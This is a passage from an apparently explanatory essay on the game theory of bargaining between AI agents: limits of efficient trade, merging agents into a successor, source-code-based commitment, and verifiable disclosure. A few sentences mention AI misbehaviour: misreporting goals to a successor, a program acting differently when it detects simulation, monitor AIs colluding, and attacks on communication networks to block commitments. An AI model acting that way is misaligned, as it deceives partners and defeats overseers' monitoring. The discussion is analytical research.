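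Crawford also studied mechanisms that give such traders a reason to report honestly, given their mistaken beliefs. Among these, Myerson and Satterthwaite's mechanism is still the best when values are evenly spread. With other distributions, a designer can sometimes use the traders' mistakes to benefit them, and the impossibility of full efficiency does not carry over completely. By contrast, *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends the impossibility beyond Bayesian equilibrium to a wider family of solution concepts, which are rules for predicting how players will behave.

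### The size of the loss

The theorem proves that some loss is unavoidable, but it doesn't give the size of the loss. For many distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed how to find the best mechanism, so traders who know their distributions can calculate how much they will lose. Nobody proved a bound that holds for every pair of independent distributions until about four decades later.

McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, gave a partial answer by showing that the traders can get at least half of the efficient gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. Deng, Mao, Sivan and colleagues removed the condition on medians in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021), but with a much weaker guarantee. They proved that if the right trader makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the two always get at least a tenth of the efficient gains.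 An appendix improves this to 1/8.23, about 12 per cent.

Later work raised the guarantee to about 32 per cent. In one known example, even the best mechanism gets no more than 74 per cent, so the worst case had to lie between the two. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best mechanism always captures at least half of the efficient gains when values are independent, and that no larger fraction holds for every pair of distributions. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) finds the same worst case for markets in which many buyers and sellers have to pair up.

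A loss of nearly half requires fairly unusual distributions. In the family that Liu and colleagues constructed, A almost always values the plot at close to 1 and B almost always values it at close to 0, so worthwhile sales are rare. There is also a small chance that A's value is exactly 0, and an equal chance that B's is exactly 1. The best mechanism allows a sale only if at least one of these happens, so it loses the gains from all other pairs. For a very similar family of distributions, however, the proportion lost shrinks towards zero.

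Simple rules can do worse than the best mechanism. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies the rule in which a coin flip decides whether the buyer or the seller makes the final offer. This rule yields three quarters of the gains from efficient trade when values are evenly spread, but the paper cites examples in which it yields less than half.

The loss also looks smaller as a share of the plot's total value. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the plot is worth 1/2 on average if A always keeps it, 2/3 under efficient trade and 41/64 under the best mechanism, which is 96 per cent of the efficient value. The 84 per cent figure counts only the traders' gains from trade, so it is the relevant measure of how much of a deal's benefit private information destroys.

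The guarantee of one half also relies on a rule under which honesty is best only on average, so each trader needs a correct estimate of how likely the other's possible values are. Traders who distrust such estimates might prefer a rule under which honesty is best whatever the other reports. Liu and colleagues note that if no payment may be wasted, the only such rules traders would willingly join are fixed prices and lotteries over them. Babaioff and colleagues report that these rules guarantee no fixed fraction of the efficient gains, however small. Allowing the traders to burn money can help a great deal in particular cases under this stricter standard, but Babaioff and colleagues also proved that it still provides no such guarantee.

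## Does the theorem apply to a merger?

A and B can treat a merger as a sale in which A sells its cooperation to B. Suppose again that merging would give them 100 units to divide, and that each has an outside option only it knows. The seller's value in the theorem is then the least A would accept, which is its outside option. The buyer's value is the most B would give A, which is 100 minus B's own outside option. Merging is worthwhile whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's.

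If the outside options are independent and each can take any value in a continuous range, a merger matches a sale exactly, and all the results about a sale apply to it. For example, when each outside option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, the best procedure without a subsidy has the agents merge only if they would together gain at least 25 units.

The theorem applies only if there is some chance that merging is not worthwhile. If neither agent could have an outside option above 50, they could agree to split the 100 units equally without having to ask about each other's outside options. More generally, a fixed split works whenever their highest possible outside options add up to 100 or less. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends largely on how much a merger saves compared with how uncertain the agents are about each other.

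### Private strength and private goals

The theorem fits a merger less closely when the private information is about strength. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), which applies game theory to advanced computer agents, lists both the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem and Fearon's account of war as reasons rational agents may fail to cooperate. In Fearon's account, A's strength affects what B would get from a fight, whereas in the theorem, a seller's value for a plot does not affect what the plot is worth to the buyer.

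Suppose A and B are contesting 100 units, and A's chance of winning a fight is equally likely to be 80 or 20 per cent. Only A knows which. Fighting costs each side 10 units, so a strong A expects 70 units from a fight, and B, which doesn't know A's strength, expects 40. A procedure that always avoided the fight would have to give a weak A as much as a strong one, because a weak A could say whatever a strong A says. For both agents to join willingly, it would have to give A at least 70 units and B at least 40, but there are only 100. Both agents know that a fight would waste 20 units, yet no procedure they would both willingly join can always prevent it. If fighting cost each side 20 units instead, a strong A would expect 60 and B 30, so a split of 65 for A and 35 for B would satisfy both, whether A was strong or weak.

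Private goals create another difficulty, because the successor acts on whatever goals the agents report. In the example of the two plots, a successor that gives both utilities equal weight will exchange the plots, so A gets 6 and B gets 4. But if A, which values the plots at 6 and 3, reports 4 and 5 instead, the successor will turn both into wetland, because B values them at only 2 and 4. A then gets 9 by its true utility function, and B gets nothing. A's reported values still add up to 9, so B could not detect the lie by checking the total. Inspecting the successor would not help either, since it does maximise the sum the agents agreed on.

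The theorem applies to merging goals only by analogy. A sale is a yes-or-no decision, with payment in something both traders value equally, whereas a successor chooses among a vast number of policies. Chances in a lottery over weights can serve as a rough form of money, but how much A would give up for an extra 1 per cent chance is also private information. Critch left this problem open in his work on machines that serve two owners. He noted that an owner might exaggerate how good its alternatives are to get more weight, or misstate its beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem more important to it.

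### Does it help to bargain only once?

A successor that has everything both agents know can make later decisions without bargaining, so merging would avoid some of the costs of trade that Dai listed. But A and B have to agree on the weights before they build the successor, while each still has private information and a reason to exaggerate, so the difficulty moves from the later trades to the merger talks.

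Even so, settling many questions in one negotiation can reduce the loss. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) showed that agents can get close to full efficiency if they link many independent copies of a decision and limit how often each agent may make each claim.

Suppose A and B have two disputes, and each would gain 2 units from winning one of them and 1 unit from winning the other. If they settle the disputes separately, each will claim that the current one matters more to it, so they might as well toss a coin each time. Each then expects 1.5 units in total. Now suppose each may call only one dispute important. Neither has a reason to name the one it cares about less. If they name different disputes, each wins the one it named and gets 2 units.

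The same method works for sales. Suppose A owns 500 plots, and its value for each is equally likely to be any of five numbers. A must report each number for exactly 100 plots, and B faces a similar rule. B then buys every plot for which its reported value is higher than A's, at a price halfway between the two. A can no longer exaggerate the value of every plot, and it would gain nothing by swapping its reports between plots. Sometimes A has to misreport a few values because its true ones do not fall exactly 100 to each number. Jackson and Sonnenschein found that the proportion of such errors shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so it falls to about a tenth with a hundred times as many plots.

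*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the published paper, but the main theorem still holds. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined mechanism for two-player bargaining, whose losses shrink exponentially as the number of linked problems grows.

This method suits a merger because a merger is all or nothing. If A happens to value all 500 plots highly, the rule forces it to understate many of those values, and it may expect to lose by trading. Jackson and Sonnenschein let an agent in this position withdraw, but only from the whole package. Their result would fail if agents could choose plot by plot whether to take part.

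The method depends on private information coming in many independent pieces, such as how much A cares about each of 500 plots. But A has only one outside option and one level of military strength, and limiting how often it may claim to be strong doesn't help if it makes the claim only once. Merging can therefore reduce the losses from many small secrets, but not from a single large one.

### Agreeing before anyone has a secret

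Agents who do not yet know their types may willingly join the efficient mechanisms of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, even though agents of some types would expect to lose.

In the merger example with outside options of 20 or 60, and an 80 per cent chance of 20, getting honest reports required a 44–56 split whenever the reports differed, which an agent with an outside option of 60 would refuse. But A and B would both agree to this rule before learning their outside options, because each expects 50.4 units under it, compared with 28 if they stay apart. An agent that then learns its outside option is 60 expects 3.2 units less from the rule than from staying apart. It would prefer to leave, so the rule works only if it cannot.

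Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how the limits of contracting depend on whether agents commit to a mechanism before or after they receive their private information. AIs may have little chance to commit beforehand. An AI that can negotiate probably already knows a good deal about its own goals, so it could make an early commitment only about things it has yet to learn, such as what a survey will find or which agent will be stronger in ten years. The AIs' developers could agree before training them, but then the developers would be the ones bargaining, and they would have private information too.

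Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares early deals to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy only if they agree to it before lightning strikes the house. The article also notes that parties who agree early give up later opportunities to reflect and understand more.

### Starting with shared ownership

In the theorem, one trader owns the whole plot. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) considers partners who each own a share of an asset and whose values for it are independent draws from the same distribution. It proves that partners with equal shares can always transfer the whole asset to whoever values it most, with no subsidy and every partner willing to take part, whatever their value for it. This is never possible if one partner owns everything. With two partners and evenly spread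 values, it is possible as long as neither owns more than about 79 per cent.

Shared ownership helps because it gives each partner mixed incentives. A seller wants to overstate its valuation of the asset and a buyer wants to understate it, but a partner that owns half the asset may end up buying or selling. If its valuation is in the middle of the range, it expects to sell about as often as it buys, so it has no reason to misreport.

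With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one partner owning a share r, the partners must together receive an average of at least

1/3 + (r² + (1 − r)²)/2

if all types are to take part and be honest. Giving the asset to whoever values it most yields 2/3 on average. When r is 1, the requirement is 5/6, and the partners fall short by 1/6, just as the traders did in the theorem. When r is 1/2, they need only 7/12 and have 1/12 to spare.

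Equal partners can use an auction in which the higher bidder takes the whole asset and pays the other the difference between their bids. In equilibrium, a partner who values the whole asset at v bids v²/2. If A values it at 0.4 and B at 0.8, they bid 0.08 and 0.32, so B pays A 0.24 for a half share worth 0.2 to A and 0.4 to B.

This result is useful for assets that two AIs already control together. It might also improve on a coin toss. Cramton and colleagues got the idea from a US Federal Communications Commission plan to award cellular-telephone licences by lottery. They argued that the applicants would do better to form a cartel and hold an auction among themselves, because a lottery creates a sole owner, who cannot then resell efficiently. Two AIs could likewise bid for an asset before tossing a coin for it, if they had some means of payment. But shared ownership does not stop them from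 lying about their outside options. Each AI gains by seeming to have a better alternative, whatever its real alternative is, so it lacks the mixed incentives that keep a partner honest.

### Checking one agent's report against the other's

The theorem also assumes that A's type reveals nothing about B's. In 1988 the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that when types are correlated, a mechanism can use one agent's report to check another's.

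Suppose four fifths of agents are still 20-types, but agents tend to meet their own type. A 20-type has a 90 per cent chance of facing another 20-type, while a 60-type has a 40 per cent chance of facing a 20-type. An outsider requires any agent that claims 60 to accept a bet. The agent wins 20 units if its partner also claims 60, and loses 30 if its partner reports 20. An honest 60-type breaks even on average. If the agents split the 100 units 36–64 when their reports differ, a 20-type would gain 11 units on average by lying if there were no bet. The bet makes honesty the better choice, because a 20-type that claims 60 expects to lose 25 units on it. Every worthwhile merger goes ahead, and the outsider breaks even on average.

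The agents could not make these bets with each other, because if both claimed 60, each would owe the other 20. They also need to know the odds accurately. If a 60-type had an even chance of meeting a 20-type, it would expect to lose 5 units on the bet and would do better to stay out of the merger. The weaker the correlation, the larger the bets have to be, which is a problem for agents with limited resources. Two AIs with similar training might well have correlated types, but someone would still have to work out how strongly. Jackson and Sonnenschein assumed independent types so that their result would not depend on such bets.

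An outsider could also pay the agents to be honest. In the original example, where types were independent, the agents were 6.4 units short of covering these payments themselves. But they could already complete most of the worthwhile mergers without help, so a subsidy of that size would raise the total they produce by only about 0.9 units. The rest would make the agents richer. An outsider might still pay if it would otherwise suffer from conflict between them.

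### Virtual utility

If none of these remedies is available, A and B have to settle for the best arrangement that gives them both reason to be honest. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) distinguishes six standards for judging an arrangement. An observer can evaluate the agents' welfare before they know their types, when each knows only its own, or when all the types are known. At each stage, the observer can compare the arrangement with every conceivable alternative or only with incentive-compatible ones. An arrangement that passes a test against only incentive-compatible alternatives is *incentive efficient*. In Myerson's example of a seller and a buyer with two possible values each, the best plan misses a worthwhile sale one time in twelve, but it is incentive efficient because no plan that gives the traders reason to be honest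 does better on average.

Incentive-efficient arrangements maximise a weighted sum of utilities, as a single agent would, but the utilities are distorted. Economists call these distorted versions *virtual utilities*.

In the merger where each outside option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, the best procedure merges the agents only if they would gain at least 25 units, meaning their outside options add up to 75 or less. This is the same as increasing each outside option by a third and merging the agents whenever the increased figures add up to 100 or less. If A's outside option is 30 and B's is 50, merging would gain them 20 units. But the procedure counts the outside options as 40 and about 67, which add up to more than 100, so the agents don't merge.

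The inflation reflects what it takes to keep agents from overstating their outside options. It grows with the outside option because more types could gain by claiming a higher one. Adding one third is just enough to balance the budget.

An agent that knew the outside options were 30 and 50 would merge, whatever weights it gave the two utilities, because merging could give both agents more. A pair using the best feasible procedure therefore fails the single-agent test. It behaves like a single agent that has slightly different goals and values independence too much.

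The distortion also depends on types that neither agent has. If each agent's outside option is 20 with 80 per cent probability and 60 otherwise, the best procedure treats a 60-type as if its outside option were 80. Merging with a 20-type then just breaks even, so the procedure can leave one in seven such mergers undone. At even odds, no distortion is needed to keep the agents honest, and the same two agents always merge. Their goals and outside options are the same in both cases, and only the probabilities they assign to each other's type differ.

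These arrangements may also be hard to maintain. Holmstrom and Myerson gave an example of an incentive-efficient rule that everyone might vote to replace, and they called rules that can survive such a vote *durable*. Once a successor controlled the resources, it could enforce a rule whether or not the rule was durable. But if the rule requires A and B to stay separate, they never build a successor, so they have to stop themselves from reopening the talks.

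### Different beliefs are a separate matter

A and B may also disagree about probabilities without either having a secret. An efficient successor then shifts weight towards the better predictor, by a rule that Critch made exact. At each step, its weight on A's expected utility is proportional to

w_A × P_A(observations),

where w_A is A's starting weight and P_A is the probability that A's original beliefs gave to everything the successor has observed, taking the successor's own actions as given. The same formula applies to B.

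In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, like the earlier bet on a wet year, each expects 27. Critch proved that no robot with fixed weights can match this policy for both of them.

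Unlike private information, this disagreement makes a deal more attractive under Critch's assumption that each party knows exactly what the other believes and has decided not to change its mind. Suppose instead that Alice is confident because she has secretly tested the camera. When she offers to bet on red, Bob should wonder what she knows, and he may refuse. If Bob would change his forecast after learning Alice's reasons, she has private information that affects the bargain. Critch suggested that Alice might give up some weight in return for Bob's information, but left the design of such an exchange for later work.

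Even if the agents have no private information, they need a way to enforce the shifts in weight. An agent that makes a run of bad forecasts will have little influence over the successor, and it will want to take its resources back if it still can.

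## Can agents that read each other's source code bind themselves?

An agent that can take its resources back can prevent a deal even when neither side has private information. Dai illustrated this with a war between two countries, A and B. Both know that A would win with probability 0.9, and that fighting would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B unless the die lands on ten. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack anyway when it loses the roll. Agreeing to the roll would therefore raise B's probability of losing its independence from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

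B might still agree to roll, because war becomes much less likely. Its expected cost of fighting falls from $1 trillion to $0.1 trillion, while its chance of staying independent falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. But if B values its independence at more than $10 trillion, it does better to fight. Paying B for its lost chance of winning in return for letting A take over would not help, because A could seize the payment once it was in control.

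Countries have no higher authority to hold them to such a deal. AIs might not need one if they can read each other's code.

### Promises in the form of programs

The two plots of land raise the same problem. Suppose A and B have agreed to exchange plots, and each decides simultaneously whether to hand over its plot. In each cell, A's utility comes first.

| | B hands over its plot | B keeps its plot |
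|---|---|---|
| A hands over its plot | 6, 4 | 0, 6 |
| A keeps its plot | 9, 0 | 3, 2 |

A gets 3 more by keeping its plot whatever B does, and B likewise gets 2 more by keeping its own. Both therefore keep their plots and get 3 and 2, although both would prefer the 6 and 4 they would get by handing them over. This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, where handing over the plot is cooperating and keeping it is defecting. The two play only once, so neither can punish the other later.

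Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let each player submit a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other and then acts. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz relied on John von Neumann's observation that a computer can treat a program both as instructions to carry out and as a file to read. In his solution, both players submit this program:

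*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If A and B both submit this program, the texts match and the exchange goes ahead. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 3 instead of 6. If B deviates, B gets at most 2 instead of 4. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that Preston McAfee had described the same program in 1984.

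This works because A's choice of program affects what B does, whereas in the original game A's action could not. It also requires that the program A shows is the one that runs, which is a separate problem, and that A cannot replace it later. The two countries could submit programs that roll the die and accept the result if the programs' texts match, and fight otherwise. This would spare both countries a war, but only if the program still controlled A's army after A lost the roll. Merging agents need to bind themselves for a shorter time, only until both have transferred everything to a successor.

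### Which bargains programs can support

Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, a general result about which outcomes program equilibria can produce. A player's *threat point* is the most it can get when the other players do whatever hurts it most. With the two plots, this is 3 for A and 2 for B. Some program equilibrium produces each outcome that gives every player at least its threat point, provided the players can reach that outcome by choosing their actions or by each randomising separately. All the players submit the same program, which plays its part in the outcome if the texts match and otherwise does whatever hurts the deviator most.

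Agents that randomise separately sometimes earn less than they would if they randomised jointly. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, gives the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two that both enter earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If the firms randomise separately and enter with the same probability, they do best with a probability of 5/9, earning about 2.8 each on average. If a coin toss decided which firm enters, they would average 5 each.

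The published version, *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), shows that two players can reach every such outcome. In the working paper's construction, each player submits a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the sum of the two numbers settles the draw, as in the lottery at the sluice, so neither player can bias it alone. If the plans differ, both play their fallback actions. Either player can also decline to commit and play the original game.

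Conditional promises can contradict each other. Suppose two retailers each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. Each advertisement must then specify a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might publish.

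A commitment can also be something other than a computer program. In another of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer whose type is known. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, while a tough one is always aggressive. Both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium.

### Cooperation by proof

Exact matching is fragile. Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy of the program, which doesn't change how it works, makes the two copies defect against each other. Two AIs from different developers would therefore have to agree on the program's exact text.

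One fix is for a program to search for a proof that the other program will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and others, uses this method to build programs that can cooperate even when their code differs. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

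Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, if a formal system that can reason about its own proofs can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.

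1. Suppose P is provable. A's program will then find a proof that B's cooperates, and B's will find a proof that A's does.
2. Both programs therefore cooperate, which makes P true.
3. The first two steps rely only on how the programs work, so the proof system can carry them out itself. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

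Löb's theorem has a short proof. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. From L and the fact that L is provable, it can prove P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. So if L is provable, then P is true, which is what L states. The system has therefore proved L, and P follows.

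Real programs cannot search forever, so a bounded version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Critch's 2016 paper adapts Löb's theorem to bounded searches to show that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the theory in Lean, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Some of its results still depend on an open question about how long certain proofs have to be.

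The greater difficulty is applying the method to actual AIs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) warns that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be hard or impossible to prove anything about its output.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. But if two programs each run the other to copy its move, the simulations never end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with some small probability ε. Otherwise, the program simulates its opponent's response to it and copies that response.

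Suppose A and B both use this program with ε set at 0.05. A's program will probably run B's, which will probably run A's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating outright, so eventually one does, and every program before it copies that choice. Both agents therefore cooperate. The chain contains an average of 1/ε programs, or 20.

Now suppose A submits a program that always keeps its plot. With probability ε, B's program cooperates outright and A gets 9. Otherwise B's program sees A's defect and does the same, so A gets 3. On average A gets

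9ε + 3(1 − ε) = 3 + 6ε,

which is 3.3 when ε is 0.05. This is 0.3 more than A would get if B always defected, but much less than the 6 it would get by cooperating. Defecting pays only if ε is above one half. B loses a little by being open to exploitation, since it gets 1.9 on average instead of the 2 it could have secured by keeping its plot.

A cannot do better by defecting only some of the time. If A cooperates with probability q, B's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and A's average utility is

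3 + 6ε + (3 − 6ε)q.

When ε is below one half, this increases with q, so A should always cooperate.

Lowering ε protects B but requires more computing. At 0.001, a defector gains only 0.006 over mutual defection, but the chain averages 1,000 programs, which takes a lot of computing if each program is an entire AI. The calculation also assumes that A's program cannot detect whether it is in a simulation. If it could, it would cooperate when simulated and keep its plot in reality.

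Oesterheld compared his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. His method also turns other strategies for repeated games into programs. It does not achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, even with two players, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* explains that it works poorly with more than two. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, so the simulations could multiply without end unless ε were at least one half.

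*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers pairs in which A relies on proof and B relies on simulation. Löb's theorem again points to cooperation. If there is a proof that A's program cooperates, there is also a proof that B's does, because B's program either cooperates or copies what A's program does. A's program would find that proof and cooperate. The statement "A's program cooperates" therefore follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it is provable, and both programs cooperate.

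These programs all need complete access to the opponent's code. An AI might instead be able to question another AI without seeing its internal workings, or know only that the same company built them both. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial knowledge by giving each program a probability for every program its opponent might be. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and produced more cooperation in a model of a population where more successful programs spread. They treat this partly as a danger, because AIs meant to monitor each other could use the transparency to collude.

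### Too many possible bargains

The folk theorem permits good bargains, but also many other outcomes. Both agents always keeping their plots is still an equilibrium. So is an arrangement in which B always hands over its plot and A does so with probability 0.6, which gives A 7.2 and B 2.4. If the roles are reversed, A gets 3.6 and B gets 4.8. If each agent submits an exact-match program for the arrangement it prefers, the programs do not match, so both agents keep their plots, and A gets 3 and B gets 2.

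Kalai and colleagues acknowledged in the working paper that their construction needs "substantial coordination" to improve on the threat points. Proof and simulation let agents cooperate without agreeing on exact program text, but do not determine which bargain a program should insist on.

Adding agents can make the theory even less informative. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) studied promises that depend directly on other players' actions, and assumed that everyone gets the worst possible payoff if the promises conflict. With four or more players, every combination of actions is then an equilibrium, because the players can arrange their promises so that anyone who deviates alone causes a conflict.

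### Commitments can also be threats

Suppose merging would give A and B 100 units to divide, and both know that each would get 20 without merging. If A cannot commit, B can ignore a demand for 79, because A would rather accept 50 than walk away. But if A shows B a program that will refuse anything below 79, B's best choice is to accept 21. B can use the same strategy, and if both commit to demanding 79, the merger fails and each gets 20.

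As Bastianello and Ismail note, the economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1956 that an irreversible commitment could serve as a threat. The folk theorem depends on threats, since its programs punish a deviator as severely as they can, even if the punishment also hurts the agent that carries it out.

An agent may therefore try to commit before its partner does. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, expect AIs to compete to commit first. They cite earlier research in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. They also suggest that an agent might attack the communication network to block others' commitments.

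Some of the evidence comes from blockchains, shared digital ledgers on which traders submit small programs that buy and sell for them. The operator that decides the order of the trades can see these programs before they take effect, simulate the results, and insert its own trade just before someone else's, at that trader's expense. Revealing code is therefore risky for its owner if those who can read it do not have to reveal theirs.

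### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that cannot agree on the best bargain may still avoid the worst outcomes. In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how players act that leave each player at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. For example, two parties about to fight over a territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, with the same odds of winning as the war. The lottery replaces only a war that would have happened anyway, so neither side has to concede anything to avoid the war.

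*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) builds this idea into programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains a default program and first works out what outcome the two defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

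In their example, two AI assistants have to choose a time for their users to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and a third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the users don't meet and both get 0. Suppose each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. Without renegotiation, the users don't meet. If both programs switch to the third slot when their choices clash, each user gets 1.

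DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that a player expects to do at least as well if it adds some renegotiation to its program. The result holds even if the player predicts its opponent incorrectly, but the player must be certain that the opponent will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

The original dispute can return, however, because the first and second slots are also better than no meeting, and the assistants may disagree about which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program's offers. A rule then chooses an outcome that both would accept.

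Their main theorem guarantees each player a minimum payoff, which is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. For the two users, the efficient outcomes are the first and second slots, so each user's minimum is 1. A player that would otherwise end up below its minimum loses nothing by offering to accept outcomes that bring both players up to their minimums. The offer can raise the opponent's payoff to its minimum but no higher, so the opponent has little reason to respond by bargaining harder. If both players make such offers, both get at least their minimum.

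The proof needs another assumption about punishment, that each player is certain its opponent will not respond to these offers in a way that hurts the player. The players must also make the offers even when they expect to do equally well without them. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the players can read each other's programs exactly and know each other's payoffs, so agents with private information would need some way to reveal it.

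The guaranteed minimum can also be too low to matter. In the example of the two plots, turning both into wetland is efficient but gives B nothing, and using both for computing is efficient but gives A nothing. Each agent's minimum is therefore zero, which is less than it gets by keeping its own plot, so the theorem does not help them agree to an exchange. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the minimum cannot be raised in general. When players' interests partly conflict, they can always hold beliefs under which they get no more than the minimum, even if their programs renegotiate repeatedly.

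## Can agents prove what they privately know?

Most results on program equilibrium assume that players know each other's payoffs. Two AIs planning a merger might not, since either could be hiding a good outside option or pretending to have one. If they can only make unverifiable claims ("cheap talk"), neither can tell whether the other is doing this, but verifiable disclosure prevents an AI whose outside option is worth 20 from passing for one whose option is worth 60.

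### Why silence becomes bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that when people can prove good news, bad news tends to come out as well. Suppose merging gives A and B 100 units to divide, and everyone knows that B's outside option is 20. A's outside option is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, and A can prove its value. Each agent gets its outside option and half of what is left, so A gets 40 units plus half of its outside option. If A proves nothing, B assumes that A's outside option is the average for the types it expects to stay silent.

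If every type stayed silent, that average would be 30 and A would get 55. A 50-type would get 65 by proving its outside option and a 40-type would get 60, so both would disclose. Once B expects this, it infers an average of 20 from silence, and a silent A gets 50. A 30-type therefore discloses too and gets 55. Silence then yields 47.5, so a 20-type discloses to get 50. Only the 10-type has no reason to disclose, and B can infer its type from its silence. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

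Proof would also solve the merger problem in which 80 per cent of agents have an outside option of 20 and the rest have one of 60. Without proof, the agents were 6.4 units short of what they needed to pay those with 20 not to claim 60. If a claim of 60 requires proof, those payments are unnecessary and every worthwhile merger can go ahead.

Some agents are worse off when claims can be proved. In the example with five types, A gets 55 whatever its type if nobody can prove anything, but a 10-type gets only 45 after unraveling. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) finds that a sender may do better on average in every equilibrium with provable claims than in any with cheap talk, and that the reverse is also possible.

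### Why an agent might still stay silent

Proving what it knows may cost an agent more than it gains. If A must spend 6 units to prove its outside option, a 20-type that does so ends up with 44, but it would get 45 by staying silent, even if B took it for a 10-type. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives a general condition for full unraveling when managers can pay to disclose what they know about their firm's value. Full unraveling is possible if and only if the disclosed value is practically certain to be at least as large as the cost of disclosing it. Even then, there may be other equilibria in which some managers say nothing.

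B may also doubt that A has any proof, a case the economist Ronald Dye studied in 1985. Suppose half of all agents have no means of proof, whatever their type. Some silent agents then have good outside options, which raises the payoff from silence to about 52.9 units. A 20-type would get only 50 by proving its outside option, so it stays silent. A 50-type without proof gets about 52.9 instead of the 65 it would get with proof.

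The example also assumed that B would share the gains with an agent that revealed everything. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies what happens when the side that receives the evidence can then set the terms. Suppose A is selling a plot that is worth nothing to A and is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to B. If B proves that its value is 0.8, A charges 0.8 and B gains nothing. If B proves nothing, A charges 1/2 and loses half of the worthwhile sales. B can do better by proving only that its value lies between 1/2 and 1, or between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on, with each range half the size of the last. A then does best to charge the lowest value in the range, so every sale goes ahead and B keeps some of the gain.

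All three patterns can be equilibria. Under assumptions that cover this kind of bargaining, Ali and colleagues proved that voluntary disclosure can produce almost any pair of average payoffs achievable under some rule for releasing B's information. Two AIs able to prove anything they privately know could therefore still end up in an equilibrium where they prove nothing and miss worthwhile deals.

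### Proof that exposes a weakness

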